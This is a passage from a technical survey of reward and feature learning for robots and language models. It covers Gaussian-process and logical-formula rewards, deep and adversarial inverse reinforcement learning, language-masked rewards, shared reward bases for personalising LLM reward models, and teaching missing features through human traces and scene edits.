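The method learns the relevances together with the rewards at a selection of states. It chooses values that make the demonstrations probable under the maximum entropy model and the rewards probable under the Gaussian process, with a penalty that pushes the relevances towards 0. It then infers the reward of any other state from its similarity to the selected ones. The optimization problem isn't convex, so the search can get stuck in a local optimum and sometimes needed restarts from random points.

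They tested it on a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects. The reward was positive near both of two colours, negative near the first colour alone and zero elsewhere. No weighted sum of the distances to those colours can express this reward. For each training grid, they made four new grids with the objects placed at random. With 16 or more short demonstrations, the Gaussian process performed as well as the true reward, and it continued to do so as they added irrelevant colours.

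FIRL was consistently worse. It assumes that demonstrations are perfect, but these contained mistakes, so it built an overly complex reward under which the mistakes were optimal.

In a second test, a driver went as fast as possible except near police vehicles. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than FIRL and maximum entropy on the training roads but much better on new ones. The older methods had learned rewards that worked on the training roads but relied on the wrong features. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tests that are hard for a weighted sum of features. They expected maximum entropy to do about as well as the Gaussian process when someone already knows good features.

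The engineer still has to supply the distances to each colour of object or type of vehicle. An object whose colour has no distance feature wouldn't affect the reward.

### Logical formulas

A Gaussian process doesn't produce a list of features that an engineer can read. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) returned to explicit formulas. Like FIRL, its method combines yes-or-no tests supplied by an expert, but its features can overlap, whereas FIRL's tree puts each state in exactly one group.

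The method doesn't fix the number of formulas in advance. Its prior, the *Indian buffet process*, allows any number but favours few. The prior assigns tests to formulas one at a time. The m-th test joins an existing formula with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier tests in that formula. It may also start new formulas, α/m of them on average, so a larger α leads to more formulas. A sampling program then repeatedly changes the tests in a formula, their negations or the weights, and tends to keep changes that improve the fit to the demonstrations.

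On a grid like the one above, the true reward was 1 near both colour 1 and colour 2, −2 near colour 1 alone and 0 elsewhere. The method found four features, while FIRL produced 21:

| Weight | Learned feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | colour 1 closer than 3, colour 2 closer than 2 |
| −11.53 | colour 1 closer than 3, colour 2 not closer than 2 |
| −7.29 | the same, and colour 3 closer than 9 |
| 0.51 | colour 3 not closer than 9 |

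The first two features are exactly right, but the other two are spurious because colour 3 has no effect on the true reward. A state near colour 1 alone gets −18.82 if an object of colour 3 is within range and −11.02 if it isn't. The robot would avoid the state either way, but moving an irrelevant object could change the length of its detour.

In new grids, the method did about as well as the Gaussian process when the demonstrations were perfect, and better when a fifth of the actions were random. It was slightly worse on the highway.

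Choi and Kim also used 500 taxi trips in San Francisco. One learned feature penalises turning on a highway unless the turn is a soft right, as onto an exit ramp. The method predicted 48.7% of the route correctly, compared with 42.8% for maximum entropy using the experts' tests directly. A Bayesian method with the same tests reached 46.9%, so the new formulas probably account for only about two percentage points of the gain.

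FIRL and Choi and Kim's method both need yes-or-no tests. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses continuous measurements instead, generating polynomials of the state variables and selecting among them automatically. For an angle and a speed, the candidates might include both values, their squares and their product. Matching the averages of a variable and its square also matches the variable's spread. The engineer no longer has to think of the features but still chooses the state variables.

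According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, methods that build features from simpler ones work only when the supplied features can express the reward.

### Neural networks on the raw state

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. Training follows the maximum entropy gradient, with one extra factor from the chain rule, as *Watch This* (2016) explains:

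∇L(θ) / m = Σₛ (μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s)) · ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ

Here μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrations visit state s on average, and μ_θ(s) is how often the model predicts they will. If people pass through a state in 80% of runs and the model predicts 50%, training adjusts the network to raise the reward there. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ is φ(s), and the formula becomes demonstrated minus expected feature counts.

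The inner layers of the network replace hand-written features. Wulfmeier and colleagues also added convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of a map, so that an engineer doesn't have to compute spatial features beforehand. Their network matched the best existing methods on standard benchmarks and outperformed them on one where the reward varied sharply from place to place. Someone still has to choose the network's inputs and structure, and the method no longer guarantees a single best solution.

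The formula also requires calculating the expected number of visits to every state, which is impractical for a robot arm. *Guided cost learning*, by Finn and colleagues, instead estimates the comparison from sampled trajectories. According to the survey, it runs a controller to collect samples, fits a simple local model of how the robot moves, and uses that model to improve the controller. The engineer therefore doesn't need to supply the dynamics, the rules for how actions change the state.

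### Separating the reward from the dynamics

A flexible reward can also encode facts about how the robot moves. Suppose a robot has to push a cup along a row of cells to a coaster at the right-hand end. A reward of 1 for every "right" command explains the demonstrations, and so does a reward for having the cup on the coaster. If a technician reverses the motor so that "right" moves the cup left, the first reward leads the robot to push the cup away from the coaster, while the second still works.

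Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) designed *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* to recover the second kind of reward. A classifier learns to tell the person's steps from the robot's, while the robot's policy π learns to make its steps hard to distinguish. For a step from s to s′ by action a, the classifier's estimate that it came from the person is

D = exp(f(s, s′)) / (exp(f(s, s′)) + π(a | s))

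f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The robot keeps g as its reward. The function h describes how promising a state is, so the difference between the two h terms can give credit for progress towards the coaster. Adding this difference to a reward doesn't change which policy is best, because the h terms cancel along a trajectory except at its ends. When the dynamics change, the robot discards h and plans with g alone.

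Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, and the dynamics link the states closely enough.

This solves the reversed-motor problem because having the cup on the coaster is still good, however the robot gets it there. A laptop on the table, by contrast, changes which states are good. If the state description omits the laptop, g can't respond to it. If the description includes the laptop but no demonstration did, the training data doesn't determine how g should respond.

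### Coincidences in a few demonstrations

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) that a network trained on raw measurements has to learn which features matter and how to combine them at the same time. With few demonstrations, it can easily pick the wrong features. If people demonstrate only path C with the laptop there, "longer than 6" separates C from A and B just as well as "over the laptop" does, so the demonstrations would give FIRL no basis for choosing the correct split.

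More flexible methods can go wrong in more ways. Suppose the robot also has 20 irrelevant yes-or-no tests, and a coin toss decides each test's result on each path. Each test has a one-in-four chance of separating C from both other paths, so about five of the 20 will. Joining two different tests, either of which can be negated, gives 760 combinations, and about 143 of them will also separate C.

Repeating the demonstration in the same scene won't eliminate any of them. If people demonstrate in three scenes where the irrelevant tests vary independently, the expected number that still pick out the chosen path falls to 0.08 for single tests and about 2.2 for combinations. A robot that can build more complex features therefore needs more varied scenes.

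Mehta and Losey try to get more out of each input. Their network learns from comparisons between what the person did and slightly distorted versions of the same motion. For a demonstration ξ and a distorted version ξ̂, the network's probability that the person's version is better is

P(ξ better than ξ̂) = exp(R(ξ)) / (exp(R(ξ)) + exp(R(ξ̂)))

and training pushes this towards 1. One demonstration can provide many such comparisons. Corrections must also score higher than the part of the robot's motion that they replaced, and rankings enter as comparisons directly. The robot trains three networks and asks people to compare trajectories on which the networks disagree.

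In tests with simulated teachers, the network coped with a missing feature without needing hand-written ones. The tests measured regret, which is the true reward of the best trajectory minus that of the robot's trajectory. When the robot knew only the distance to the goal, the network had less regret than a weighted sum on the laptop and cup tasks, but the difference on the table task was not significant (p = 0.074). On all three tasks, the network also did better than a method that had received ten extra demonstrations of the missing feature.

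Mehta and Losey then had 15 people teach a real robot arm, giving six inputs for each learning method. Their network had less regret than adversarial inverse reinforcement learning when the task was to stay close to the table or to scoop and pour with a cup. It beat all three alternatives when the task was to keep away from the person. People also rated it as the best learner, although they didn't find it significantly easier to teach.

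These results are encouraging for learning a new task from little data. But the researchers tested each robot on the task it had just learned, so a network that relied on a coincidence in the training scene could still have scored well.

### Telling the reward what to ignore

In Masked IRL, published in November 2025, Hwang and colleagues use language to rule out some of these coincidences. The language model that marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state matter is GPT-4o, and its marks form a *mask*. Training minimises

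L = L_IRL + λ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

where L_IRL is the maximum entropy loss, mⱼ is 1 if the mask marks number j as relevant and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each change is random noise between 0 and 1. Suppose the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", and a change in the human's position raises a state's reward from 2.0 to 2.6. The loss goes up by 0.6λ, so training pushes the network to ignore where the human is. Changing the laptop's position adds nothing to the penalty.

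Setting every unmarked number to zero would be simpler, but then the network could never use a number that the language model had wrongly left out. In the experiments, zeroing worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, while the penalty was effective with both.

The mask's accuracy depends on how clear the instruction is. When instructions were clear, the language model marked every relevant number, and 79% of the numbers it marked were relevant. That share fell to 53% when people said only "Stay away" or "Table". Hwang and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5, compare the demonstration with the shortest path and complete the instruction. Its suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time, and the share of marked numbers that were relevant rose to 71%.

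To test the method in simulation, the researchers defined five features of the arm's motion. People could want more or less of each feature, or not care about it, which gives 242 possible preferences. The network trained on 40 of these and then briefly on 30 new ones. The researchers measured how often it picked the better of two trajectories in rearranged scenes. With ambiguous instructions, the full method scored 21.4% higher on new preferences than a network that received the instructions without masks or clarification.

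Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. For preferences the network hadn't trained on, the robot chose trajectories with 44.8% less regret than those chosen using the network without masks. With perfect masks, the reduction was 59.4%.

The method generalised well in simulation with as few as five demonstrations per preference, but with 40 training preferences that is still 200 demonstrations. The mask can also remove something the person cares about but didn't mention. If someone who dislikes high paths only asks the robot to stay away from the laptop, the language model may mark the arm's height as irrelevant.

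The rearranged scenes always contained the same table, laptop and human. If someone puts a phone next to the laptop, none of the 19 numbers gives the phone's position, so the language model can't mark that position as relevant.

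## Learning a shared set of features from many tasks or many people

Demonstrations of one task give a robot little evidence about which features matter, since many features fit a few demonstrations equally well. Other tasks and other people can provide more evidence. People who disagree about how to carry coffee may care about the same few things but weight them differently. If so, a robot can learn the features from everyone's behaviour together, and then learn only a few weights for each new person or task.

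### Splitting rewards into a basis and weights

Suppose three people each rate four paths across the table. Paths A, B, C and E are the same as before, so E differs from B only in going round the laptop. These three people care only about length and height. To keep the example short, the robot observes their rewards directly instead of inferring them from choices. The table of rewards is the product of two smaller tables:

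```
  A    B    C    E       weights       A   B   C   E
[-10   -7   -9   -7]     [1  2]
[-11  -11  -15  -11]  =  [2  1]   ×   [-4  -5  -7  -5]
[ -7   -6   -8   -6]     [1  1]       [-3  -1  -1  -1]
```

Each row of the left-hand table holds one person's rewards. The middle table holds each person's two weights, and the right-hand table holds the shared *basis*, which here is negative length and negative height. The robot starts with only the left-hand table and works out the other two. With 100 people and 1,000 paths, the left-hand table would have 100,000 entries, but 200 weights and 2,000 feature values would reproduce them all.

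The robot then has to learn only two weights for a newcomer. If the newcomer's reward for B is 6 higher than for C and 1 higher than for A, then 2w₁ = 6 and −w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2. With these weights, the robot can predict the newcomer's reward for any path.

The factorization isn't unique. The features "length plus height" and "length minus height" can give the same rewards as "length" and "height" if the weights change, so a single learned feature may not match anything a person would recognise.

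The *span* of the basis is the set of rewards that some choice of weights can produce. Suppose another newcomer has the first person's weights, 1 and 2, but also loses 4 for any path over the laptop. Their rewards are −14, −11, −9 and −7, so they prefer E to B by 4. These rewards are outside the span, because the basis gives B and E the same reward under any weights. A least-squares fit gives weights of 0.94 and 3.48 and a reward of −8.2 for both paths. The fitted weights wrongly suggest that the newcomer strongly dislikes height, and the robot ranks B joint first when the newcomer ranks it third.

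The basis leaves out the laptop because nobody in the first group cared about it, even though the robot's camera may detect it. The teaching risk, which measures how much of the newcomer's weight vector lies outside the span of the basis, is 0.87. The robot might add the laptop if it keeps updating its basis, but it never can if the basis is frozen.

### Learning from one task after another

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of a Dictionary of Primitive Tasks*, Mangin and Oudeyer (2013) present an algorithm that learns a *dictionary* of simple reward functions shared by all tasks, along with mixing coefficients for each task. They compare this to a child learning a new ball game who already knows how to run, grasp and throw. They tested the algorithm on a toy problem with a randomly generated dictionary and tasks that were weighted sums of its entries. The learned dictionary let the algorithm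 represent additional tasks more accurately from one short demonstration. Learning each task separately failed in parts of the space that the demonstrations hadn't covered. They give no figures, and their tasks shared a dictionary by design.

Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that arrive one at a time. A household robot might learn to load the dishwasher and later to set the table, and breaking a glass is bad in both tasks. They write the weights for task t as

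θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = L s⁽ᵗ⁾

Here θ⁽ᵗ⁾ contains one weight for each of d hand-written features. The k columns of L are weight vectors that all tasks share, and s⁽ᵗ⁾ sets how much of each column the task uses. For each new task, the algorithm follows four steps:

1. Run maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on this task alone to get a first estimate, θ̂.
2. Sample trajectories and measure how their feature counts vary. The resulting matrix H shows which errors in θ̂ would most reduce the fit to the demonstrations.
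3. Find the s that minimises (θ̂ − Ls)ᵀH(θ̂ − Ls) + μ‖s‖₁. The first term keeps Ls close to θ̂ where it matters, and the second pushes most entries of s to zero.
4. Update L so that it suits this task as well as the earlier ones.

The computation per task doesn't grow with the number of tasks, and the robot doesn't have to revisit old demonstrations. When an old task comes up again, the robot can repeat step 3 with the latest L, so what it learned from setting the table can improve how it loads the dishwasher.

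Mendez and colleagues generated 100 tasks in a grid of coloured objects, each with rewards for two to four of the five relevant colours. They generated another 100 from simulated drivers with different preferences for lane and speed. They tested the learned rewards in new random layouts on all 100 tasks in each set, including those that hadn't been used to learn L. Once L had been learned from enough tasks, the method learned more accurate rewards than maximum entropy applied to each task separately. When step 3 was repeated, it also outperformed the Gaussian process method of Levine and colleagues, and took 17 seconds per grid task compared with that method's 1,008. The columns of L that they inspected described the area around particular colours.

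An unusual preference can change L, because step 1 estimates θ̂ without using the shared columns. But the number of columns is fixed, and Mendez and colleagues chose it from their knowledge of the environments. Two columns can't represent length, height and the laptop independently, however much L changes. And because L only recombines the hand-written features, it can't add one that the engineer left out.

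### Pretraining with successor features

Demonstrating 100 tasks is a lot to ask of a person. BASIS, the method in *Basis for Intentions*, instead learns its features through ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator, where an engineer supplies the rewards. It relies on *successor features*. If the reward for each step is φ · w, the successor features of a policy π are the discounted sum of φ that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s:

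ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

These are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, calculated separately for each starting state and action, so the expected total reward is ψ^π(s, a) · w.

Suppose a robot moves a cup in three steps, and the second step passes over the laptop. One feature counts steps and the other counts steps over the laptop, so φ is (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0) at the three steps. With γ = 0.9, the successor features are (2.71, 0.9). For someone with weights of −1 and −4, the movement is worth −6.31. For someone who doesn't mind the laptop, it is worth −2.71, and the robot can calculate this without simulating the movement again. These values apply only to this way of moving the cup, and the first person would probably prefer another.

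During pretraining, a neural network learns one φ for all tasks and a separate w for each, so that φ · w predicts the reward. It also learns ψ. When someone demonstrates a new task, BASIS freezes φ and starts w at the average of its pretraining values. It then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable, while keeping ψ consistent with φ.

In one experiment, an agent first learned to pick red, orange or green fruit in separate tasks. The demonstrator then picked 80% red and 20% orange. In two driving simulators, the demonstrators had new combinations of preferences, such as a particular speed and following distance. BASIS came closer to the demonstrator's reward than three other methods in all three environments, and needed less than a third of the demonstrations to match the best of the three. In the fruit task, the agent still earned 15 less than the demonstrator's reward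 of 40 after 10,000 demonstrations.

Only part of this advantage seems to come from pretraining. Without pretraining, BASIS still matched or outperformed the three other methods on fruit picking and the highway, but it did badly on a roundabout.

The paper says the method's main limitation is that it needs relevant pretraining tasks, and it assumes that the demonstrated task comes from the same distribution as those tasks. The fruit test easily meets this assumption because a preference for red and orange is a mixture of rewards the agent had already trained on. Someone who picked fruit only from the left side of the grid would be a harder test. Allowing φ to change during the demonstrations made little difference in the highway test, possibly because the pretrained features already covered everything that mattered there.

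### Language models with many users

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that scores a response y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs of responses in which someone chose the better one. A single score for everyone can't satisfy both a user who wants short answers and one who wants long answers, so several recent methods give each user u their own reward:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

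The noisily rational model turns these rewards for two responses into the probability that the user prefers one to the other. The software learns φ from many users' choices, so for a new user it has to learn only w_u.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model that represents each prompt and response as 4,096 numbers. It learns a small basis of reward functions, each a weighted sum of these numbers, and models each user's reward as a weighted average of those functions. For a new user, it keeps the basis fixed and fits only the weights in that average. On PRISM, a dataset of feedback on language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy in predicting which responses new users preferred, from about four examples each. A single reward shared by everyone reached 61.0%.

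These figures are unreliable. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRe's released code formatted preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a learner could identify the preferred response from its punctuation. Fixing this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. The paper also reports that the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published results.

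Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, begin with a table of users' choices like the table of path ratings. They factor it with singular value decomposition, which finds the best approximation with a given number of basis functions. They train a neural network to reproduce those basis functions from the text, then refine the network and the weights together. Starting from random values instead made the results much less stable.

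To learn a new person's weights, the method picks the pair of responses whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain, asks which one the person prefers, updates the weights and repeats. It did as well with 15 questions chosen this way as with more than 40 chosen at random.

Their main tests combined new users with new prompts, but the users were simulated by language models. On prompts from PRISM, a language-model judge preferred the personalised response to the standard one 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. With instructions that the PRISM participants had written for themselves, the rate was 61.9%.

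Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each answered 15 questions. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the basis came entirely from simulated users.

### Allowing for uncertainty about a newcomer

A few choices may fit many different weights. In April 2026, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, proposed to represent each user as a Gaussian distribution, with a position for what the user seems to want and a spread for how uncertain this is. A network turns each of the user's choices into a Gaussian and combines them, giving more influence to the more certain ones. Each basis function has a Gaussian of its own. The user's weight on basis function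 k depends on the distance d_k between the two:

w_k = exp(−d_k² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ² / τ)

With two basis functions at squared distances of 1 and 3, and τ = 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Calculating the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds per new user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that search for the best fit. Training also gives less influence to pairs of responses on which a user's basis functions disagree.

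Lee and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on the same data, starting from a different language model. Their accuracy on unseen users was:

| Method | Simulated users | Summaries of Reddit posts | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Variational reward factorization | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

LoRe's advantage over a single shared reward nearly disappears here. Shenfeld and colleagues' method scored 94.4% on the simulated users it had trained on but only 81.1% on new ones, although in this test it couldn't choose its own questions. The new method consistently performed best, but with real people it gained only 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points.

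### Separating shared and personal preferences

A personalised reward model can outperform a standard one without having learned anything personal, if its basis simply describes better what most people like. Eldagla and colleagues test for this by splitting each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share w̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. Setting every δ_u to 0 shows how much these deviations contribute. Unlike LoRe, the method allows negative weights, so two people with opposite tastes can share one basis function.

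They applied it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. The main comparison used 200 of the Community Alignment users. On that dataset, the method was 3 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model. Removing the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The result was no different for users with more than 200 labelled pairs.

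Personal weights didn't improve predictions for 60 unseen users either. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of these users' choices. Fitting δ_u to five of a user's choices lowered this to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 gave 66.1%.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether their method could find personal preferences they knew existed. They created 60 simulated users with conflicting tastes. With a single basis function, their method reached 89% accuracy, while LoRe scored 51%, about as good as guessing, because LoRe then gives every user the same weight of 1. When they added strong opposing preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences between people, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that the frozen 4,096 numbers don't represent well.

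This doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues, who retrained the whole language model and so could learn different features. Their method also changed the training objective, so its small gain over a single shared reward may not come entirely from personal weights.

### Choosing the number of basis functions

Using more basis functions brings more people's reward functions within the span, but each new person then has to answer more questions. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 and kept the number that best predicted held-out choices. Lee and colleagues did the same with 4 to 20, choosing 8 for two datasets and 12 for PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues tuned their other settings with 8 basis functions, then tested 1 to 20 and found similar gains over the original reward model across that range.

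Shenfeld and colleagues suggest singular value decomposition as a shortcut for choosing the number of basis functions. It measures how much of the users' choices each additional function explains, and the right number is roughly where adding more explains little more. On their PRISM-based data, this agreed with the accuracy results, where accuracy improved little beyond six functions.

All these procedures favour preferences that are common in the training population. Suppose 99 people rate the four paths like the first person in the example, and one other person also cares about the laptop. Ignoring the laptop adds at most 32 to the squared error, or about 0.1% of the sum of the squared rewards. Neither held-out accuracy nor the levelling-off point would justify adding a basis function for the laptop, though it matters a great deal to that one person.

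### Preferences absent from the training population

An "unseen user" in these tests is usually a new person from the same population as the training users, since the researchers took both groups from the same dataset. The simulated users in the table all mix the same ten reward models, and those behind Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteer study combine the same 14 traits, such as verbose, concise, formal or humorous. Good accuracy on such users shows that a few weights can capture a new mixture of known preferences, but not what happens when someone cares about something that nobody in training cared about.

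Lee and colleagues report that unseen PRISM users spread across the basis functions much as seen users do. One would expect this from two halves of one population. One also can't tell from the weights that a newcomer is far from every basis function, because the weights depend only on differences between squared distances, so squared distances of 101 and 103 give the same weights as 1 and 3.

In the volunteer study, some participants almost always preferred the personalised response, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the basis may have covered too few attributes to improve on the standard response for everyone.

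Eldagla and colleagues tested the shared part of the reward on a different dataset. The weights learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model and 70.5% for weights learned on Community Alignment itself. The datasets differ in both users and prompts, so this doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

A more direct test would exclude everyone with a particular trait from training, such as people who like humour, and then introduce users who have it. None of the four language-model studies did this. They all keep the basis fixed for new users, so if humour is outside its span, more answers from such a user would only refine the weights on other features.

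## How people can teach a missing feature directly

When none of a robot's features explains a person's correction, the person often still knows what was wrong. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot stops and asks the person to teach the missing feature separately, and only then learns how much weight to give it.

Bobu and colleagues ask the person for *feature traces*. The person places the arm where the feature is strong and moves it to where the feature is weak, so that the feature's value keeps falling along the way. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person starts with the cup directly above it and moves the cup away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. The person could instead label individual states with numbers, such as 0.8 for a cup that is nearly above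 the laptop, but a network would need a great many labels, and people are unreliable at giving precise ones. Unlike a demonstration, a trace doesn't have to complete the task, and it includes places a good demonstration would never go.

### From traces to a feature

A trace contains a lot of information because every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 31 states therefore gives 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network φ takes in raw measurements, such as the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects, and produces the feature's value. For two states s and s′, the model's probability that s has the higher value is

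P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the noisily rational model applied to a feature instead of a reward. It allows for small movements in the wrong direction.

The ordered pairs don't connect one trace to another, so Bobu and colleagues also assume that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value. Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

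where the first sum runs over the ordered pairs and the second over pairs of starts and pairs of ends. Suppose the network gives one state a value of 0.9 and a later state in the same trace 0.5. This pair adds 0.51 to the loss, and it would add 0.91 if the values were the other way round. If the two states are the starts of different traces, the bracket contributes 1.43, and it would contribute its minimum, 1.39, if the values were equal. Ten traces of 31 states give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 pairs of starts or ends. To compensate, the researchers include each of the 90 five extra times and set λ to 10.

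Sometimes a trace can't start at the feature's highest value. One feature in the experiments penalises passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. For a trace that starts between the objects, the person can give a percentage to show how strong the feature is there.

### Adding the feature during a task

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the details of the full procedure:

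1. The robot carries out its plan. When someone pushes the arm, it records the push and estimates β.
2. If the estimate is at least 0.1, the robot updates its weights as usual and replans.
3. If the estimate is lower, the robot pauses, asks for traces and trains a network on them.
4. It adds the network to its list of features with a weight of 0.
5. It goes back to the recorded push, calculates how the push changed each feature count, and updates the weight of the feature that changed most, which is normally the new one.
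6. It returns to where it was before the lesson, replans and continues.

Step 5 is necessary because traces teach the robot what the feature is, but not how much the person cares about it.

In the three-path example, suppose the robot has learned w₁ = 1.04 and w₂ = 1.56 on the clear table and takes path B over the laptop. The person pushes the arm onto path C, which is two units longer and equally low. With only the old features and a step size of 0.2, the robot would lower w₁ to 0.64. This would make a correct weight wrong, and the robot would still prefer B, which would score −4.76 compared with −6.04 for C.

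Suppose instead that the robot responds to the push by requesting traces, and learns a feature that equals 1 above the laptop and 0 away from it. Path B spends four time steps above the laptop, so the push lowers the new feature's count by 4. This is the largest change in any feature's count, so the robot raises w₃ from 0 to 0.8 and leaves w₁ unchanged. B's reward falls to −9.96, below C's −8.84, so the robot takes the detour. It can return to B when someone removes the laptop, provided the feature follows the laptop rather than its old place on the table.

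### Results with experts and novices

Bobu and colleagues first provided the traces themselves, using a real seven-joint arm. They taught six features, including height above the table, the cup's tilt and distance from a person. They compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features to work well. The feature for two objects needed more, and with ten traces the network learned only its general shape.

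The next experiment tested whole rewards. In each of three tasks, the arm lacked one relevant feature, for the laptop, the table or the person. The researchers compared the reward learned using traces with one from a maximum entropy network, which learned from demonstrations using the raw measurements and the robot's existing features. They chose informative demonstrations and gave the network more data, with an average of 61 states per demonstration compared with 31 per trace. The reward learned using traces was still closer to the true one at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001). It improved steadily with more traces, while the network's reward showed no such trend. With ten traces or ten demonstrations, the trace method also led to better trajectories between 100 pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

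In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds used a mouse to move a simulated arm, because the pandemic ruled out meeting in person. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces for each of three others. The features learned from their traces were much closer to the true ones than those from an untrained network (p < 0.0001). They were not significantly worse than features the researchers had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096), though 12 people may have been too few to detect a real difference.

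The researchers then added these features taught by novices to the robot's list and supplied the corrections themselves. The resulting rewards were more accurate than those of the network trained on expert demonstrations from the real arm (p < 0.0001).

The advantage was less consistent when the robot started with no features. People taught each feature separately, and the robot then learned the weights from one to three demonstrations. With expert features, the trace method planned better than the network when the reward had two or three features (p = 0.0097), and about as well when it had one. With novice features, it had no reliable advantage in reward accuracy. The novices had a difficult task because they had to judge three-dimensional distances on a screen, but the result still suggests that errors add up when every feature comes from an inexperienced teacher.

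Traces reduce the problem of coincidental correlations but don't remove it. The arm's state included 27 numbers for positions and nine for the orientation of its hand. When the network received all 36, it learned poor features for distance from a person and for a laptop in a new place. The main experiments therefore used only positions or only orientation, depending on the feature. An automatic method chose correctly between them about 85% of the time.

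The researchers also supplied the objects' positions, which a real robot would have to work out from its sensors. According to *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), teaching a concept such as "upright" directly from sensor data takes an unrealistic number of human labels. The paper's method first learns the concept from object positions in a simulator, which takes few labels, and then uses the learned concept to label a large set of simulated sensor data.

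### What moving the arm leaves unclear

When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, they also lengthen its path, change its posture and move it further from the table edge. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a learner can fit the correction perfectly using any of these changes as the explanation.

*QuickLAP* (2025) measured a similar ambiguity in corrections that affected both obstacle avoidance and progress towards a goal. The error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 when the robot also used what the person said. A version that left the push out of the weight update did just as well, but its language model still received a description of the push.

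Several traces can rule out some explanations. If one trace leads away from the laptop towards the table edge and another leads away from the edge, distance from the edge can't explain both. A cup right beside the laptop is harder to rule out, because most traces that move away from the laptop also move away from the cup. If nobody moves the laptop, no movement of the arm can show whether the person cares about the laptop or about that part of the table. For the test with a laptop in a new place, Bobu and colleagues therefore collected traces with the laptop in various positions.

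### Moving the objects instead

In Ngui and colleagues' method, FERRET, the person teaches the missing feature by changing the scene. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. In the three-path example, the robot would keep taking path B while the person slid the laptop out from under the path. The path's length and height would stay at 5 and 1, and the arm's posture wouldn't change, so none of these could explain why the motion became acceptable. People can also give ordinary traces, which they need for preferences about the motion itself, such as speed.

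An edit can be ambiguous, since moving the laptop away from the arm may also move it away from a cup on the table. How much this matters depends on which relationships the learner can represent. Ngui and colleagues compared two kinds of model.

The *relational model* describes the scene as a list of pairs, each consisting of the robot's hand and one object. For each pair it records their relative position and distance, the object's type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. It also records the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. The same small network g scores every pair r_o, and the model combines the scores:

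φ = softplus(τ · log Σₒ exp(g(r_o)/τ)), with τ = 0.5

The part in brackets is close to the highest score. If the laptop scores 2 and the cup scores −1, the bracketed part equals 2.001, so the cup makes almost no difference. The softplus function keeps the value positive, and the model then rescales it to between 0 and 1. Because positions are relative, moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the hand right, so the model can learn from both kinds of trace.

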